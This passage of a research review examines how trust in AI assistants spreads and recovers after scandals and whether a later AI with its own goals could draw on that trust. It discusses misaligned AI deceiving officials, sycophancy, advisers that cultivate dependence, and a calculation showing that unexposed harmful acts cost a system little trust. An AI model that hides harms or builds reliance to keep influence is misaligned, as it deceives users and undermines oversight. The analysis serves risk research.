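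The right amount of spillover also depends on the kind of fault. If *s* is only 10%, bad news about A raises the first user's estimate for B from 10% to 19%. This might apply when a company hides a defect, which reveals something about its managers but little about its competitors. Sycophancy is more widely shared, as Cheng and colleagues' tests of leading models showed, so someone who learned in April 2025 that ChatGPT flattered its users had good reason to wonder whether Gemini did too.

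### Whether trust carries over

There is much less evidence on whether trust carries over than on whether distrust does. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a theory of "trust transfer", in which trust in familiar things, such as smartphones and search engines, carries over to generative AI before people have tried it. The theory gives a plausible reason for trust to spread but doesn't predict how much. In the closest experiment, by Biswas and colleagues, participants carried both good and bad opinions from one task to the next, but the same assistant did all the tasks.

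When ChatGPT was still new, a researcher interviewed for Boston University's *Can We Trust ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence to Do Humans' Work?* speculated that easy access to the chatbot might raise trust in other technologies. In Gallup's polls, trust in businesses' use of AI rose until 2025, which fits this idea, but fell the next year. Too much else changed over those years for the polls to show whether good experiences with ChatGPT caused the rise.

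A trusted brand could also help a new model, as Google's reputation may have helped Gemini in Japan. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to use the same new model under either a familiar brand name or an invented one, then compare how often each group followed its advice. Repeating the test after news of a scandal involving the familiar brand would show whether distrust in a brand carries over to a new model as much as trust does.

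Most users probably do not think of a new model as a new system. In the government studies, participants knew that the second algorithm worked for a different state. Someone who opens ChatGPT after a model change sees the same name and the same window, and may transfer all their trust or distrust of the product to the new model without asking whether it resembles the old one, whatever they believe about AI in general. Goodwill toward a brand does not always carry over, however, as the protests over GPT-4o's replacement showed.

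Distrust may also stay with an organisation after it has withdrawn a system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this lasting damage to credibility "legitimacy debris". From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm.

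The resignation shows that the political damage lasted, but it doesn't measure public trust. The harm also outlasted the algorithm. Government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. People who still distrusted the tax authority may have been responding to how it was treating the victims at the time, whereas a company can usually correct a chatbot's absurd answers within days.

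### When a competitor fails

The more people think AI systems are alike, the less one company gains from another's failure. A user who concludes from a ChatGPT scandal that OpenAI is careless has a reason to switch to Gemini, but one who concludes that chatbots are unreliable doesn't. The experiments by Longoni's and Manoli's teams can't show how often people switch, because the researchers asked about another algorithm or about AI in general and didn't offer a choice between named products.

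One of Longoni and colleagues' additional studies suggests that people generalize more from an algorithm's error than from a person's or a brand's. They told 299 people about wrongly calculated unemployment benefits and attributed the error to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make such errors. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. A headline that blames "AI" may therefore hurt Google's competitors more than one that blames Google.

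This could give companies a reason to blame their software. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm. If both findings hold for chatbots, a company that blames the algorithm protects its own reputation but spreads distrust to other companies' systems. Critics of Gemini's historical pictures put much of the blame on Google's staff and their politics, which may have limited the damage to trust in other chatbots.

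Longoni and colleagues also cite research that found a brand's scandal hurts its competitors more when the brand or the fault is typical of the industry. For instance, a scandal over Burger King's meat could lower people's opinion of Wendy's. By the same logic, ChatGPT's failures should lower trust in other AI systems more than a lesser-known chatbot's failures would, because many people see ChatGPT as the typical example.

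Outside the laboratory, the clearest possible example of a company gaining from a competitor's failure is in driverless cars, where Waymo expanded after General Motors gave up on Cruise. But fear of self-driving cars remained high after Cruise's accident, so Waymo may have gained customers because it had one fewer competitor, rather than because public trust in driverless cars had grown.

Google's chatbot Gemini gained net trust in a year when most leading AI brands lost some, so opinions of AI brands don't always move together. However, no evidence links Gemini's gain to a particular failure by another system, and Google was also adding features and users that year.

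An assistant may lose fewer users when people lose trust in AI generally than when they lose trust in that assistant alone. If people distrust every chatbot equally, their alternatives are to ask a person, search for themselves or do without. Those options are often slower, so someone may keep using the chatbot that failed.

### People who use assistants every day

None of these experiments tested whether people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude every day still see them as one group. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to stop people from judging other systems by one system's failure. In Longoni and colleagues' study, technology workers did this about as much as the general public, and in another sample the effect did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge.

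But even the technology workers, who knew about AI, had probably never used the second algorithm, so the first one's failure was the most relevant thing they knew about it. A daily user of Gemini who reads that ChatGPT gave someone dangerous advice can also judge Gemini by the hundreds of answers it has given them. The news should affect that user's opinion of Gemini much less than their opinion of an assistant they have never tried.

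Comfort with technology may also help. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, the gap between algorithms and people was statistically reliable only among participants who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41, so many participants were above that threshold, but people who use AI every day are probably less likely to be.

Research on other machines also suggests that experience helps. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguish between a driver losing trust only in the automated function that failed, such as adaptive cruise control, and losing trust in the car's other automated functions as well. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research in which experienced pilots could tell reliable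 drones from unreliable ones, which can keep one bad drone from lowering trust in the rest. But a drone's failure may be easier to see than a chatbot's, since a user may never learn which of two assistants gave the worse advice about a mortgage.

Daily users can therefore probably judge each assistant separately on tasks where they can check the results. They have much less evidence about whether an AI would deceive them or break into a computer system. A Gemini user can learn almost nothing from a thousand good recipes about what Google's agents would do unsupervised, so news about OpenAI's agents may be the best evidence they have. As a result, doubts about integrity may spread further among regular users than doubts about competence.

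## Could a later AI system with its own goals still draw on public trust?

The successor-system argument is that a later AI with its own goals could shape society through the trust people now place in assistants. The objection is that trust falls too quickly after an exposed failure for any system to depend on it for years. The episodes and experiments so far show how trust falls and returns. A separate, mostly theoretical literature covers how an AI would turn trust into influence.

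### How AI might gain influence through advice and dependence

The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when ChatGPT's forerunner GPT-3 was new, comes close to the argument's first and last premises. It says an AI could influence a person without permanently changing their mind in one conversation, as long as it became the source of advice they trusted most and they came back before the effect wore off. The essay imagines an assistant that is right about everyday matters its user can check, so the user also believes it on questions they can't check and lets it choose and summarise their news. The essay gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called its estimates "very made-up numbers".

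A later forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, applies a similar idea to politicians. In its main example, an AI falsely tells a busy politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. Many of the AI's surprising claims have turned out to be true, and the politician has no particular reason to doubt this one. The essay argues that it will be "in your interest to trust what the AI says", although people imagine a persuasive AI as a salesman.

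*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that does not depend on premise 3. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, spend money and pay taxes. If AI takes over that work, they will no longer need people, and people will lose much of the influence they have through voting, striking and choosing what to buy. No AI has to seek power for this to happen, because companies that keep close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar "cycle of escalating reliance", in which AI systems start by writing emails and end up managing supply chains too complex for anyone to follow.

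The objection applies directly to the two essays, because their arguments depend on people believing what an AI tells them. It is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, where a company may hand decisions to AI because its competitors have, even if its managers distrust the AI. Public distrust would slow that process only if it led to something like new laws or boycotts.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, provides a mathematical model of how use could turn into dependence. A person and an AI adviser interact in rounds, and the adviser can do nothing except send messages. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, so ε measures reliance. It changes by the rule

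new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how much a message builds reliance and δ is how much reliance fades between rounds. With an assumed η of 0.1 and δ of 0.025, reliance rises from zero towards 80%, the level at which the gain in each round equals the loss. Oberman's illustration is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, finds them usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

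In Oberman's model, an adviser rewarded by the user's approval in each round benefits from building reliance only if the relationship is long enough. In one example, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The adviser needs no goal beyond approval for this to happen. However, the model leaves out exposed failures, so reliance can fade but never collapse. It shows how dependence might grow without scandals, but doesn't address the objection that scandals will interrupt that growth.

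### The case for the objection

An assistant influences people only as long as they keep asking it questions and acting on the answers. Most users can stop at any time or switch to a competitor within minutes. A system whose plan depended on public trust for ten years would have to keep that trust through every scandal in that time, including scandals about other companies' systems if distrust spreads.

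The more people an AI system tries to influence, the more likely it is to be exposed. To shape a society, it would have to influence a great many people, and any of them could publish a conversation that seemed wrong. If it tried to steer users in a billion conversations, and only one in a million seemed suspicious enough for a user to post, that would still produce 1,000 posts. In April 2025, users' examples of ChatGPT's flattery spread widely on social media within days of an update, and OpenAI withdrew it.

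Some competitors and newspapers would look for such failures, because exposing one could win them customers or readers. Organisations that suffer harm also have reason to speak up, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Revealing that a system had been pursuing its own goals would damage trust in its integrity, and the experiments with the accountant suggest that people treat one proven act of dishonesty as evidence of character.

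Manipulating people may also not be easy for AI. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that natural selection should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, so brief contact with someone they don't trust shouldn't change their important decisions. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* concludes that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could not easily rely on persuading individuals. It considers long-term dependence a better subject for research.

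### Failures that nobody exposes

However sharply people react to AI failures, they can react only to those they learn about. GPT-4o was already siding with its users months before an update made its flattery obvious. An AI that gave slightly slanted advice about mortgages or elections might do more harm but lose less trust than one that insulted its users.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. All of its numbers are assumptions. Suppose a system commits one harmful act a year, each act that becomes public costs it 10 points of trust, and half of any loss returns within six months. In the long run, the average loss of trust is

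exposed failures per year × points lost per failure × average time a point stays lost.

If half of the remaining loss returns every six months, a lost point of trust stays lost for an average of 0.72 years (six months divided by the natural logarithm of 2). This lowers average trust by about 7 points when every act becomes public and by about 0.7 points when only one in ten does. An ordinary poll could not detect the smaller difference. The table gives the results for faster and slower recoveries.

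| Time for half of a loss to return | Average loss if every act is exposed | Average loss if one act in ten is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 6 months | 7.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 years | 28.9 points | 2.9 points |

The speed of the fall doesn't affect these averages, because each point stays lost for just as long whether people lose the 10 points overnight or over a month. With six-month recovery and every act exposed, a slower fall reduces the deepest loss only slightly, from 13.3 points to 12.6. Both figures exceed 10 because some damage remains from earlier years. Speed matters more if a system needs people's trust on a particular date, such as the day of a vote, because trust that collapses the week before can't recover in time.

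Real recovery times have varied as widely as those in the table. After the Tempe crash, general trust in automated vehicles returned within about a month, faster than in the table's first row. In AAA's surveys, fear rose by ten points, and at most two of those points had reversed nine months later. At that rate, half the increase would take at least 22 months to reverse, though the survey's margin of error is too wide to take that figure literally.

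The calculation treats every exposure as separate and equally damaging, which probably makes hidden failures look safer for the system than they are. If each of ten acts has a 10% chance of becoming public, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, and one exposure can prompt an investigation that uncovers the rest. People who learned that an assistant had misled them for years would probably lose far more than 10 points of trust. If they lost 50 points and took two years to regain half of them, a single exposure every ten years would lower average trust by about 14 points, twice as much as the yearly failures in the original example.

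However, competitors may be less eager to expose each other's failures than the objection assumes. If one scandal reduces trust in every AI system, a company that reveals a competitor's failure also damages itself. Exposing failures would then depend more on journalists, independent researchers and the people harmed.

### Reliance that outlasts stated trust

An AI system could keep its influence after people stop saying they trust it, as long as they still act on its output. ChatGPT's audience kept growing while Americans' opinion of AI worsened. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that chatbot companies can shape people's decisions and emotions "while users actively distrust their intentions". *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports online experiments in which people followed an algorithm's advice on an ethical dilemma even after learning of a reason to distrust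 it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this gap directly. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that this behavior had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

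The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered performance trust by 0.11. But neither had a statistically significant effect on people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

This result is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because the warnings barely lowered trust. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, about as much as performance trust did, and the data are compatible with a true fall of about 0.2. A public scandal that lowered trust much further might change behaviour noticeably. The warnings also made people less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, and a chatbot has no further influence on people who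 stop using it.

An assistant's power also depends on what people rely on it for. Someone who distrusts a chatbot but uses it for recipes gives it little power over anything else. Premise 4 requires people to act on advice they can't check or to leave decisions to the system, and distrust does seem to make them less willing to do either. Few Americans, for example, would let an AI agent choose and buy a product for them sight unseen. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, supposes that this reluctance will fade as agents become more reliable and people get used to letting them make small purchases without approval.

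### Persuasion without trust

An AI might also change the minds of people who don't trust it by giving them arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

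The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, talking to a canvasser from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also poor judges of whether the information was true. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

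Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so these results don't show how well AI persuades people who distrust it. Labelling experiments come closer to testing this. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

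The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose about one point less with an AI label than with a human one, but that gap could easily be due to chance. It rose by almost the same amount with an AI label as with no label. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose little-known policies on which few people had firm views, so the results may not apply to more divisive subjects.

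Other research has found that labels do affect how people judge arguments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. But a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that an argument influenced people less. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, yet changed their moral judgments equally in response to advice from either.

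An AI label tells people the source of a message but not its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of disclosing each to 1,500 British adults, using a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points. With a prominent AI label, it moved them by 13.1 points, perhaps because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. It moved views by 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

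This last group is the most relevant to a successor system. If the system's own goals were exposed, people would know what it was trying to do, as this group did from the instructions. That might make it considerably less persuasive, but half of the effect survived among people who had just read that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Some of the remaining effect may be reasonable, since a source with an agenda can still make a good argument.

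The AI's effect on participants' views also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed them again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A system seeking lasting influence would therefore probably have to talk to people repeatedly. Participants in these experiments were paid to hold a conversation, but in ordinary life people choose which assistant to consult, partly based on trust. A system may therefore need trust to keep people coming back, even if it can persuade them without it.

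### Officials and firms

Public trust may matter less than the trust of the officials and managers who decide how governments and companies use AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that politicians will have strong incentives to believe a capable AI adviser, because those who ignore it will lose to those who listen. Their staff will use AI too, so a politician who looks for a second opinion may get it from the same source. According to the essay, rival AI systems probably wouldn't solve the problem, because they might not want to expose each other's lies or be in a position to do so, and a politician who heard two AIs disagree might ignore the dispute.

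Companies may also find it hard to stop relying on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. A business that lost trust in one of the three could switch to another, but a business that distrusted all three would have few suppliers left and might keep using a model it distrusted rather than rebuild its products.

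One reader of the essay replied that officials already deal with advisers who have agendas. Technical experts, for example, often exaggerate threats from their own field and have real influence, but democracies have survived. The reader made an exception for a world so complicated that leaders could no longer understand their choices, even with help from advisers who disagreed. The author answered that an AI would have a wider reach than any human expert because it would also summarise the documents and conversations that leaders base their judgments on.

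For now, officials and firms seem to react to risk more than the essay predicts. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* reports that many companies and government agencies are putting off using AI agents because the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes them hard to control. The institute wants faster adoption, so it has reason to emphasise delays, but it cites a federal standards body that also found security concerns holding back US agencies. Large organisations can also test a system before buying it and write conditions into the contract, which ordinary users can't do.

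Officials also answer to voters, who may object to the government's reliance on AI even if officials don't. In an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants who read about humans doing the government's work rated their sense of having lost control at 4.14 out of 7, while those who read a version emphasising the government's dependence on AI rated it at 5.43. The experiment measured unease rather than voting, but it suggests that public opinion could limit how much officials can rely on AI.

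### Would quick recovery help such a system?

A quick recovery of trust would help a system with its own goals, even though it can also suggest that people haven't overreacted and that the company has dealt with the problem. In the worked example with every act exposed, cutting the time it takes to regain half of a loss from six months to one month reduces the average loss from about 7 points to about 1. The system could then draw on nearly its full trust for most of the year, however sharply trust fell after each failure.

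Whether a quick recovery of trust is justified depends on what restores it. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about medicines and the company fixes the fault, people who then see accurate answers have good reason to trust them. Accurate answers are much weaker evidence that a system has no goals of its own, because a system with such goals could also answer accurately. People who forgave a deception because later answers were accurate would be trusting the system's integrity on evidence of its competence.

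Oberman's equation shows how reliance could return without any repair. In the earlier example, reliance settles at 80%. If a scandal halves it to 40% and the person keeps using the adviser as before, reliance recovers to about 59% after five rounds. If the person stops, η is zero and reliance fades to about 35% instead. In this model, recovery depends mostly on whether people keep using the adviser after the scandal, and most users of ChatGPT and Gemini evidently did.

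A slow recovery isn't a good safeguard either, because it keeps people from trusting harmless systems as much as dangerous ones. Someone who avoids every assistant for two years after a scandal is safe from a bad successor but also loses the help of a good one. It would be better if trust returned quickly after a company fixed a failure of competence but, after a deception, returned slowly until independent experts had examined the system. It is unclear whether people behave this way towards AI, because none of the polls taken after the five episodes tracked the recovery of competence trust and integrity trust separately.
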